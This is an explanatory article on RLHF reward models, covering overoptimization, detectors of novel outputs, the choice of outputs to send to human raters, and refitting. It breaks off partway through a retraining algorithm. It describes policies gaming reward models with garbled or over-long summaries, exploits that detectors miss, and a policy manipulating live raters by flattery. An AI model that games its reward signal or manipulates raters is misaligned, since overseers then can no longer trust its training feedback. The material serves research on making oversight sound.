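# Sending novel outputs to human raters to extend a learned model of human judgment

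## Why a learned model of human judgment fails on unfamiliar outputs

A learned model of human judgment is a program that predicts how people would rate an AI system's output. Developers fit it to ratings that people have already given, then use its predictions in place of people while they train the system. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time. The predictor is usually called a "reward model" because its score serves as the reward that training increases. It is also called a "human model" because it stands in for people. The system being trained is the policy, a rule for producing outputs, and the people who judge outputs are raters.

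A developer might train a policy to write short summaries that give a busy reader a correct idea of what each report found. Nobody can write that goal down as a formula, but people can pick the better of two summaries of the same report. So the developer collects thousands of these picks, fits a human model to them, and uses that model to score the summaries the policy writes during training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did almost exactly this at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using Reddit posts instead of reports.

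### Why developers put a model between the policy and people

The most obvious reason to use a learned model of human judgment is that asking people directly takes too much of their time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. By using a model of human judgment, they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents while people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds per pair, for a total of between half an hour and five hours of human time per task. Summaries take longer to judge. Raters spent thousands of hours on the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released.

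Speed also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers systems in which the agent does not wait for a person's answer and the person need not always be present.

The last reason to fit a human model in advance is to keep the policy from manipulating a live rater. A policy rewarded for a live person's approval gains from anything that raises it, including flattering the person, wearing them down, or adapting over many exchanges to what that particular rater falls for. Kaufmann and colleagues record the worry that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its human teacher. With a model fitted in advance, the policy may still find a summary that the model scores too high, but this doesn't change any person's opinion.

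### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each summary gets a score $s$, and the probability that a rater prefers summary A to summary B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If the human model gives A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 0.6, the difference is 1.2, and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-1.2})$, or about 77%. Scores of 11.8 and 10.6 would give the same probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict each player's chance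 of winning.

To fit the human model, the training program computes a penalty for each recorded pick, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that pick, and adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If the rater chose A in the example, the penalty is 0.26; if the rater chose B, it is 1.46. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 77% in the example to 74% and keep any prediction from going above 95%. This assumption accounts for slips of attention, which can favor either option, but not for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction.

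Developers often build the human model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. The model therefore produces a score for any text, including text unlike anything a rater has judged, and developers can't tell from the score alone whether the text was unfamiliar.

### Three quantities and two gaps

For any one summary it helps to keep three numbers apart. Its true quality, $q$, is what raters would say with full information, enough time and no manipulation. The verdict, $v$, is what raters do say. The prediction, $m$, is the human model's score. The amount by which the human model overscores a summary splits into two parts:

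$$m - q = (m - v) + (v - q)$$

The two parts of the error need different remedies. A fluent summary of a drug trial might leave out the fact that half the participants dropped out. A rater who has not read the report likes the summary, and the human model correctly predicts this. Here $m - v$ is zero and the whole error is in $v - q$, so more ratings of the same kind would only confirm the score. In another case, a summary made of disconnected stock phrases might get a high score because of a quirk in the model's fit. Any rater would reject it at a glance, so the error is all in $m - v$ and a single rating is enough to reveal it.

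Casper and colleagues write that raters can misjudge outputs because they rush, lack information, face tasks too hard to judge or are misled by the outputs themselves. They cite an experiment in which people checking summaries with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors. In an earlier project, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters approved of summaries the researchers thought fairly poor. They responded by giving raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, until raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

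*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the same distinction between the two gaps, but its experiments measure only $m - v$. They used a large "gold" model in place of human raters and defined its scores as correct, so there was no rater error to measure. Most of the evidence on how learned models of human judgment fail comes from experiments of this kind and does not cover $v - q$.

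### How training moves the policy off the rated ground

A human model's coverage is the range of outputs on which it has enough ratings to predict well. At the start of training, the policy writes summaries much like the rated ones, which usually came from it or a closely related model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that the optimized policy produces outputs different from those in the rating data, so the human model must score outputs it has no ratings for. This change is called distribution shift, and the new outputs are called novel, or out of distribution. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is little assurance that the human model will predict well on novel outputs, because those comparisons come from the old distribution.

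Distribution shift would do limited harm if the policy wandered at random. But it moves toward high predictions, and a high prediction can come from a good summary or from a large error in the summary's favor. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case. Let the prediction equal the verdict plus an independent error that averages zero, with both normally distributed. Then a summary whose predicted score lies some distance above average has an expected verdict above average by only a fraction of that distance:

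$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If human verdicts have a variance of 1 and the model's errors have a variance of 0.25 on familiar summaries, 80% of a predicted lead is real. If the error variance rises to 4 on unfamiliar summaries, 20% is real, and the rest comes from selecting summaries that the model happened to overrate.

This kind of error slows progress without reversing it, since a higher prediction still means a somewhat higher verdict. Verdicts fall only if the errors grow in the direction that training pushes the outputs. Length is the standard example. If longer summaries were better among the rated ones, the human model may keep favoring length beyond the point where it helps. Stiennon and colleagues found a bias toward length in their own human model. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited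 version 76.4% of the time, while the larger of their human models preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

The result is overoptimization: predicted quality keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao and colleagues traced the curve by drawing $n$ answers from a policy and keeping the one with the highest predicted score. They measured the distance from the original policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to produce them than the old one. Writing $d$ for its square root, the gold score followed

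$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the human model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by $\alpha/\beta$ the entire gain is gone. Larger human models had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons also softened the decline.

Real raters show the same pattern. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized lightly against an early model of human judgment, raters liked the summaries better. With heavier optimization, raters liked them less, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. At that end of the range, the summaries of a post about taking up gymnastics and a post about a broken fridge are both complaints about somebody who "stubbornly postponees" something. Raters need no special knowledge to reject these summaries, so this failure lies almost entirely in $m - v$.

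Changing the form of the scorer does not remove the problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from written grading criteria, and the policy faced medical questions outside its training set. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the score being optimized climbed to 72%. The failure is not inevitable, however. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a scorer whose stated probabilities stayed close to the policy's actual accuracy over 25,600 answers per run, and whose average reward never exceeded that accuracy. But those tasks had an answer key, which summaries of reports lack.

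### Staying close to familiar outputs

One response is to make departure expensive. The usual device is a KL penalty, which subtracts from each predicted score an amount that grows as the trained policy $\pi$ departs from the original policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\text{reward} = m(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $y$ is a summary of the given report, and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. If training has made a summary 100 times as likely as it was, the logarithm is 4.6, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the summary loses 0.46 points. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single style and to keep its summaries close to those the human model had ratings for.

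The right limit on KL divergence depends on the amount of rating data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Experiments with a gold model fit the predicted dependence on $M$ well. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, raising it further adds no gain and risks overoptimization. This threshold rises slowly with more data, and the gain rises even more slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

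The KL penalty discourages departures from the original policy whether they are good or bad. Suppose the policy begins to put a report's main results in a small table, which readers would much prefer, but the original policy wrote such summaries a million times less often than ordinary ones. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the table's predicted score must be about 1.4 points higher than an ordinary summary's just for the two to become equally common, according to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A garbled summary that was equally rare needs the same lead. An output with zero probability under the original policy keeps zero probability whatever its score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also criticizes the penalty for falling uniformly on all deviations, and in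 its experiments a stronger penalty increased safety but reduced exploration.

Developers can loosen the KL limit during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term may come to dominate training, causing updates to shrink, so it periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that, on a summarization task, weakening the penalty over time worked better than holding it fixed, and resetting the reference worked better still. Both methods let the policy move further from the original reference, but neither provides new information about the quality of the outputs it produces there.

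Pessimistic scoring is more targeted. It replaces the prediction $m$ with $m - \lambda s$, where $s$ measures the human model's uncertainty about the output and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. With $\lambda$ at 1, a familiar summary with a prediction of 1.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 1.6, while the table, with a prediction of 2.4 and an uncertainty of 1.0, scores 1.4. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that the method works if $s$ is small for typical outputs and large for atypical ones. But the same penalty can also reject good outputs because they are atypical. If raters would have scored the table at 2.4, the policy has given up a real improvement, and nobody can detect the mistake without ratings.

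### Asking people about the new outputs

The other response is to go and get the missing ratings. The bound from Aouad and colleagues assumes that developers choose the comparisons without any information about which outputs are good, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. Adaptive collection is what this response consists of:

1. The policy produces outputs, and the human model scores them.
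2. A detector, a rule that measures how novel each output is or how uncertain the human model is about it, flags the outputs that pass a threshold.
3. Raters answer queries about the flagged outputs, each query asking them to judge one output or compare two.
4. Developers add the new ratings to the old ones and refit the human model, which extends its coverage.
5. The policy trains against the refitted model, and the next round begins.

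Sending new outputs to human raters is about as old as the human model itself. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, people compared clips of the agent's current behavior while the human model was still learning from their earlier answers. Raters approve the table if it is as good as it looks, which leaves the policy free to use it, and they reject any garbled summary that the human model overrated, which lowers its score.

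The flagged outputs come from a policy trained to raise predicted approval, so raters, like the human model, may rate some of them too highly. If raters approve a bad summary, retraining adds their mistake to the human model as if it were a correction.

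## Detecting unfamiliar outputs and choosing which ones people rate

A policy may write millions of summaries during training, but raters have time for only a few thousand. Developers usually score every output with a detector, then use a selection rule to decide which ones go to raters.

Novel outputs are a sensible place to look for the human model's errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) called a response unsupported if it contained wording that the distribution behind the rating data would never produce. When both responses in a pair were unsupported, the human model matched a gold model's preference only 58.10% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew as the policy trained.

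### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of human models that a developer trains on the same ratings, each from a different random start. Where ratings are plentiful, they pull all the members toward similar scores. Elsewhere the members extrapolate differently, and the spread of their scores serves as the detector. If $K$ members give an output $y$ the scores $m_1(y), \dots, m_K(y)$, with average $\bar m(y)$, the spread is

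$$s(y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(m_k(y)-\bar m(y)\big)^2}$$

Suppose four members of an ensemble score an ordinary summary at 1.52, 1.76, 1.84 and 2.08, and a summary that puts its results in a table at 1.0, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.8. The averages are 1.8 and 2.4, and the standard deviations are 0.2 and 1.0, so a standard deviation threshold of 0.5 would flag only the summary with the table. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used this kind of disagreement to choose queries for human raters, but doing so sometimes hurt performance.

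Some of the spread can be meaningless because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. One member can score every summary of a report two points higher than another does and fit the ratings equally well. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that high variance in an ensemble may reflect only this kind of offset. If one member scores two summaries at 1.0 and 0.2 and another scores them at 3.0 and 2.2, both predict that 69% of raters will pick the first, but the formula still gives a spread of 1.0 for each summary. Computing the spread on the difference between the two scores removes the effect of the offset.

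The other drawback is the amount of computation, since every member has to score every output. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, consider this prohibitive for large language models during training.

### Distance from the rated outputs

Before a human model scores a text, it turns the text into a long list of numbers called an internal representation. Texts that the model treats alike have similar lists. A detector can therefore use a single human model to measure how far a new output's list is from those of the rated outputs.

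The simplest version compares the new output's list $h$ with the average list $\mu$ of a sample of rated outputs. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used the cosine distance

$$d = 1 - \frac{h^\top \mu}{\|h\|\,\|\mu\|}$$

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. An average can represent varied data badly, though. If raters have judged short news items and long technical reports, the average lies somewhere between the two, where nobody has rated anything.

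Xu and colleagues measure distance separately in each direction. Their human model takes two summaries at once and predicts the lead of the first over the second. If $\phi$ is the list of features for the new pair, and $\phi_i$ is the list for rated pair $i$, the uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\tau I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted chance that a rater picks the first summary of pair $i$, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are constants. Each rated pair shrinks $\Sigma$ in the direction of its own features, and $u$ falls toward 1 there.

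Suppose a single feature equals 1 in every pair and both constants are set to 1. Before anyone has rated a pair, $u$ is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. A hundred rated pairs, each with even odds, raise $\Sigma^{-1}$ to 26 and lower $u$ to 1.02. The method also divides the predicted lead by $u$. Before any ratings, this reduces a lead of 1.2 to 0.85 and the predicted chance that a rater picks the first summary from 77% to 70%.

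Some developers have only a human model's scores, without access to its internals or its training data. For them LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted the energy score, a detector from work on classifiers:

$$E=-\log\left(e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}\right)$$

A classifier's outputs tend to be higher for inputs that resemble its training examples. Energy is the negative natural log of the sum of the exponentials of those outputs, so it falls as they rise, and high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. For example, a pair of summaries with scores of 1.8 and 0.6 has an energy of −2.06.

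LeVine and colleagues tested the energy score on a human model for English summaries by translating the summaries into French, Spanish and German. The human model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%. When they translated only the original posts, it fell to 70.3%. The energy score was weak at detecting translated summaries, even though a switch of language is an obvious change. A pair with translated summaries had higher energy than an English pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold that sorted 95% of one group correctly missorted 71% of the other.

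### Prediction intervals

A human model can also predict a range for the rating, and a wide range is a warning. Pan and colleagues build these ranges in two stages from numerical ratings, such as marks out of ten.

In the first stage, the human model learns to predict quantiles of an output's ratings. Each quantile is the value that a given share of the ratings should fall below. For the 90% quantile, the training penalty is 0.9 when the estimate is one point below the actual rating and 0.1 when it is one point above, which pushes the estimate up until about 90% of ratings lie below it. Eleven quantiles, from 0% to 100%, divide the range of ratings into ten intervals, each of which should contain a tenth of the ratings.

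The second stage checks the slices against $n$ held-out outputs with known ratings. For each one, the program finds the smallest $m$ for which the narrowest block of $m$ neighboring slices contains the known rating. It sorts these values of $m$ from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer will accept. With 99 held-out outputs and $\alpha$ at 0.1, that is the 90th smallest. If that value is 7, the interval for a new output is that output's narrowest block of seven neighboring slices, and half the interval's width is the measure of uncertainty.

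Pan and colleagues prove that the interval contains the true rating with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof assumes that the new output and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. This is reasonable for outputs from the same source as the rating data. But a policy's outputs move away from that source during training, so the guarantee stops holding when the developer starts to need it. The guarantee is also an average over all outputs, so intervals that cover 90% of ratings overall could miss the rating of every summary of one kind, if that kind makes up less than a tenth of the total.

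### Uncertainty that more ratings can reduce

A model of human judgment may give a 50% chance that a rater prefers summary A to summary B because nobody has rated anything like either of them. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. The model may also give 50% because a hundred people have compared very similar pairs and split evenly between wanting brevity and wanting detail, which is called aleatoric uncertainty.

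More ratings reduce only epistemic uncertainty. In the split case, a hundred answers estimate the share of raters who prefer A to within about five percentage points, and ten thousand to within half a point, but the prediction for the next rater stays at 50%. Xu and colleagues expected little benefit from a second opinion on such pairs, so they used $u$ alone to decide which pairs to send out.

Ensemble spread also falls as ratings accumulate, even when the raters disagree, because every member learns from the same split votes that the difference between the scores is near zero. Interval width, by contrast, stays large for a summary that half of raters love and half hate, however many of them have judged it, because the quantiles describe the spread of people's ratings. Pan and colleagues use the width to give unreliable scores less weight during training, where mixing the two kinds of uncertainty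 does limited harm. Choosing queries by interval width would keep sending raters the outputs they disagree about.

### Errors that raise no flag

All of these detectors can miss an error that the human model makes with confidence. In an ensemble, write member $k$'s score as

$$m_k = v + c + e_k$$

where $v$ is the raters' verdict, $c$ is an error that all members share and $e_k$ is an error peculiar to that member. The spread depends only on the $e_k$. If every member has picked up the bias toward length, $c$ can grow with each extra paragraph while the spread stays near zero. Adding members doesn't help, since they learn from the same ratings.

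A distance detector can detect only differences that the human model's representation captures. For example, a drug trial summary that leaves out the dropouts may have almost the same features as an honest summary of a trial with no dropouts.

Energy has a worse problem, because a high score lowers it. Suppose the human model overrates a garbled summary and gives it a 4, next to an ordinary summary at 0.6. The energy of the pair is −4.03, well below the −2.06 of the ordinary pair above, so the pair with the garbled summary looks more familiar. Training a policy to raise its scores also trains it to lower its energy. Comparisons also leave the overall level of scores for each report undetermined, so energies may differ between reports for reasons unrelated to novelty.

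Intervals come from the same fitted network as the score. Pan and colleagues describe a request for a "brief and practical tip" that received one wordy reply full of bold type and repeated buzzwords. An ordinary human model gave that reply 20.0 and a good reply 8.0. Their method relies on the interval around such a score being wide. But if the network has learned that bold type is good, all the quantiles may rise together, and the interval will be narrow around the wrong value.

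Confident errors may be most common on outputs that differ only slightly from the human model's training data. LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced random words in summaries and posts. When they changed a few words in the summaries, the human model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. When they changed many, its confidence fell too, and matched its accuracy better than on intact text. They do not claim that scrambled words represent any real change in outputs. If the same pattern holds for real changes, it would be a problem here, because a policy that changes gradually produces slightly unfamiliar outputs before very unfamiliar ones.

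Detectors can also give conflicting results. *Pessimism's Paradox* compared policies that earlier training had held more or less tightly to their starting point. The more tightly held policies wrote responses closer to the human model's training data by cosine distance, yet the ensemble disagreed about them more. Both rank correlations were perfect, at −1.00 and +1.00. Which policies a developer worried about would therefore have depended on whether they flagged outputs by distance or by disagreement.

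These detectors address only the gap $m - v$ between prediction and verdict, so none would flag a summary that misleads raters in a familiar way.

### Spending a limited number of ratings

With a fixed budget, a developer could send raters the outputs with the highest uncertainty. For comparisons, a common version is entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose predicted probability $p$ is closest to 50%. Both rules score each item separately, so if the policy has just adopted an odd new style, the whole budget may go to near-copies of it.

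Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, instead score a whole set of pairs by its Fisher information, which measures how precisely the answers would pin down the weights in the human model's last layer. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two outputs in pair $i$. The information is a matrix,

$$\mathcal{I}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top$$

which has the same form as the sum in Xu and colleagues' $\Sigma^{-1}$. A pair contributes a lot if its outputs differ in ways that other pairs do not cover, and if the answer is hard to predict. Shen and colleagues compare an easy pair to a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, which says little about the strength of either player.

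A D-optimal design is the set of pairs that maximizes the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$, which makes the region of plausible model weights as small as possible. Checking every set would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues approximate the best one by ranking each pair by how fast the determinant for the full pool falls as that pair's weight in the pool is reduced. When earlier ratings exist, adding one more pair multiplies the determinant by $1+p(1-p)\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the current uncertainty about one output's lead over the other.

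Pinning down weights is only a means to a better policy. The expected value of information measures the end directly. Let $d$ be a decision, such as whether the policy should adopt a new style, let $U(d)$ be its payoff, and let $a$ be the answer to a query:

$$\text{value}=\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d)\mid a]\Big]-\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d)]$$

The first term is the expected payoff of deciding after the answer arrives, and the second is the payoff of deciding now. If no answer would change the decision, the value is zero.

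The rules can disagree even on a small problem. Suppose the policy has started trying three changes to its summaries, and the developer can ask about only one. The human model estimates each change's lead over an ordinary summary, with normally distributed uncertainty. The policy will adopt a change if its expected lead is above zero. The last column gives the value of learning the true lead exactly, which is the most that any number of ratings could be worth.

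| Change | Estimated lead | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Chance a rater prefers it | $p(1-p)\sigma^2$ | Value of knowing the true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches language halfway | −5.0 | 2.0 | 0.7% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Puts results in a table | +0.6 | 1.0 | 65% | 0.229 | 0.169 |
| Reorders two sentences | +0.1 | 0.2 | 52% | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Switching languages is the most novel change and has the highest uncertainty, but the policy will almost certainly drop it whatever raters say. Entropy sampling picks the reordered sentences, where the raters' answer is hard to predict but matters little. Fisher information and the value of information both pick the table.

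The ranking also depends on how often a change would be used. If only one report in fifty has results that fit in a table, the table's value per report falls to about 0.003, and it becomes more useful to ask raters about the reordered sentences.

These calculations assume that the human model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Suppose a garbled summary has an estimated lead of +5.0 instead of −5.0, with the same $\sigma$ of 2.0. By symmetry, its last two columns are again 0.027 and 0.004, so neither rule selects it for rating, and the policy learns to produce it. If the estimated lead is wrong and $\sigma$ is too small, the policy is exploiting an error that the loop was meant to catch. Developers can reduce this risk by reserving some ratings for random outputs and for the highest-scoring ones, regardless of uncertainty.

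### How well the selection rules work

Most experiments on selection also use a program in place of live raters, so they can't show what happens when a person misjudges a flagged output.

The most direct version of the loop is in *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues, 2025). An energy score flags likely misjudgments, an "oracle" supplies feedback on them, and the method uses that feedback to update both the policy and the human model. An oracle is any source of answers that an experiment treats as correct, so the term does not necessarily mean human raters. Srivastava and colleagues report that the human model improved on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known answers, and that the policy improved on the LM Eval Harness, a suite of language tasks. At a second workshop, they reported gains on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.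 Better average scores do not show whether the energy score catches the outputs that the human model confidently overrates.

In a broader comparison, Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing pairs, including random choice, entropy sampling and D-optimal design. They used Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a rule chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates, "golden" reward models supplied the labels, and the program refitted the model of human judgment. The two D-optimal rules, one of which took earlier ratings into account, led to more accurate rankings of new responses than the other rules did, with less variation between runs. They also did better with small batches and frequent refitting. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts helped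 every rule, entropy sampling the most.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design wastes ratings because it ignores how far the estimated lead is from zero. If the whole confidence interval for a lead is above zero, the winner is already clear, however wide the interval. They rank pairs by remaining uncertainty, which is the interval's half-width minus the size of the estimated lead. With a half-width of $2\sigma$, the changes in the table above score −1.0, 1.4 and 0.3, so this rule would also select the results table for rating.

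Skipping clear cases can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Zhao and Jun analyze $d$ unrelated comparisons, of which all but one have a true lead of 1 and the last has a small lead $\epsilon$. A rule that chooses queries by interval width spreads them almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ answers to get every winner right. Their rule stops asking about the clear cases and needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 answers and theirs needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that the main term in the number of answers a second, more elaborate algorithm needs is within a constant factor of the minimum when the true leads are bounded.

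Of these studies, only Zhao and Jun's used people's own picks, which Anthropic had recorded years earlier. They hid the picks and revealed them in batches of 50 as each rule selected pairs. Over 50 runs, human models trained on their rule's selections predicted held-out picks more accurately than models trained with five alternative rules. D-optimal design did well early and then slowed down, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. They also used the human models to choose the best of eight responses. Two judge programs favored the responses chosen with their rule over those from every alternative, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. The recorded picks cover only pairs collected at the time, so this test has no outputs from a policy exploiting the human model.

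Another reason to doubt the objective is that Zhao and Jun count a wrong prediction on a near-tie as heavily as any other, even though a policy loses little by choosing the slightly worse of two almost equal summaries. Their rule also collects most of its answers on near-ties. They leave open how the accuracy of the human model affects the policy trained on it.

Two of the studies bring the policy into the choice. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for responses that the human model and the original policy rank very differently. They sample several responses to a prompt, convert the scores and the log-probabilities to standard units, and take the gap:

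$$\text{conflict}(y)=\left|\frac{m(y)-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}-\frac{\log\pi(y)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the sampled responses. A response that scores two standard deviations above average and is one standard deviation less probable than average has a conflict of 3. Their reasoning is that one of the two models is probably wrong about such a response, and both may be. Unlike the selection rules above, this one can catch a confident error by the human model, as long as the policy gives the response a low probability.

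The safety experiment used a policy and a human model trained on different categories of harm. A gold reward model provided labels in place of people, and GPT-4o did so in a second set of runs. On the gold model's scale, where lower is safer, training without new labels ended at 3.92. Adding labels for randomly chosen responses lowered the score to −0.64, and adding labels for the same number of high-conflict responses lowered it to −2.90. With GPT-4o's labels, the scores were −1.46 for random responses and −3.53 for high-conflict ones. On helpfulness, where higher is better, the gold-labeled results were −2.32 with no new labels, 1.03 with random ones and 3.36 with high-conflict ones.

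Selecting outputs by conflict beat selecting them at random at every threshold tested. But a stricter threshold also means fewer labels, and the random baseline improved as the threshold rose, from 2.27 to −0.64 on safety. Better selection can't explain the baseline's improvement, so something else in the setup must be affecting the results. The main experiments also ran for only one round. In later rounds, the algorithm replaces the original policy with the newly trained one, which assigns high probability to whatever the human model scores highly, so an exploit the policy has already learned would no longer register as a conflict.

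Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, come closest to the value of information. They work with a fixed collection of recorded steps from simulated mazes and a running robot, and can buy the reward for only a few. They prove that the resulting policy's shortfall is at most the sum of a term that labels cannot change and a term for the reward model's uncertainty along the path of the best policy. Uncertainty anywhere else is harmless. Nobody knows the best path in advance, so their method, SURE, scores a step by

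$$\rho\,\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about the step's reward and $\rho$ measures how readily the current policy gets from that step to places it values highly. Zhang and colleagues then measured what share of states each method had to label for the policy to earn 95% of what it would earn with every reward known:

| Task | SURE | Policy-comparison rule | Reachability alone | Uncertainty alone | Random |
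|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.46% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 0.64% | 2.51% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Running robot | 0.71% | 6.18% | 4.10% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

The policy-comparison rule, from earlier work, queries the rewards that should best reveal which of several promising policies earns the most. In the mazes, choosing labels by uncertainty alone was barely better than choosing at random, because much of the uncertainty was about places that no good policy visits. In small problems where Zhang and colleagues could compute the exact benefit of each label, SURE needed as few labels as the exact calculation did. The labels were numerical rewards built into the simulations, not comparisons or human judgments. The result still suggests that, for summaries, a rating is more useful if it concerns a kind of output that the policy is likely to produce.

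Xu and colleagues replaced the human rater with a stronger program. They trained a human model on 6,766 human comparisons, computed $u$ for each new pair, and sent pairs with $u$ above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. On RewardBench, the human model alone was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 91.6%, and sending the same number at random gave 89.1%. On RM-Bench, a harder set designed to penalize a preference for style over content, sending the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, and sending the same number at random raised it to 77.1%.

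The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, which suggests that they were harder. Routing pairs by uncertainty still scored higher than random routing for about the same computing time, reaching 90.6% on RewardBench in 540 seconds, compared with 89.1% in 541 seconds.

The safety questions in RewardBench were an exception. With 42.5% of all pairs sent out, uncertainty routing scored 90.0% on them, and random routing scored 91.6%. This may be because the human model made its safety errors with high confidence, so $u$ did not flag them. On RM-Bench's safety questions, however, uncertainty routing scored slightly higher than random routing.

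Xu and colleagues also used the combined scorer to train a policy. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, was 28.1% without the judge, 28.5% when a random 17.5% of pairs went to the judge, and 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% did. These gains are small. The researchers used each of the judge's answers once, to train the policy, and did not update the human model. They suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, and call feeding the new labels back into the human model a natural extension.

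## Retraining the human model on new ratings

A new rating doesn't affect the policy until developers refit the human model. Suppose the model scores a garbled summary at 4.0 and an ordinary one at 0.6, but nine of ten raters pick the ordinary one. If no other ratings affect the garbled summary's score, the best fit to their choices puts it $\ln(9/1)$, or 2.2 points, below the ordinary one, at −1.6. Training then pushes the policy away from garbled text instead of toward it.

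The refitted model has errors of its own, and the policy will find some of them. Developers therefore repeat the process in rounds.

### One round, step by step

Wolf and colleagues wrote the process out as an algorithm that covers most of the versions in use. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy before any training against a human model. Round $k$ goes as follows:

1. The policy from the previous round, $\pi_{k-1}$, writes two outputs for each prompt in a set.
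2. Raters pick the better output in each pair. Their picks form a new set of ratings, $\tilde D_k$.
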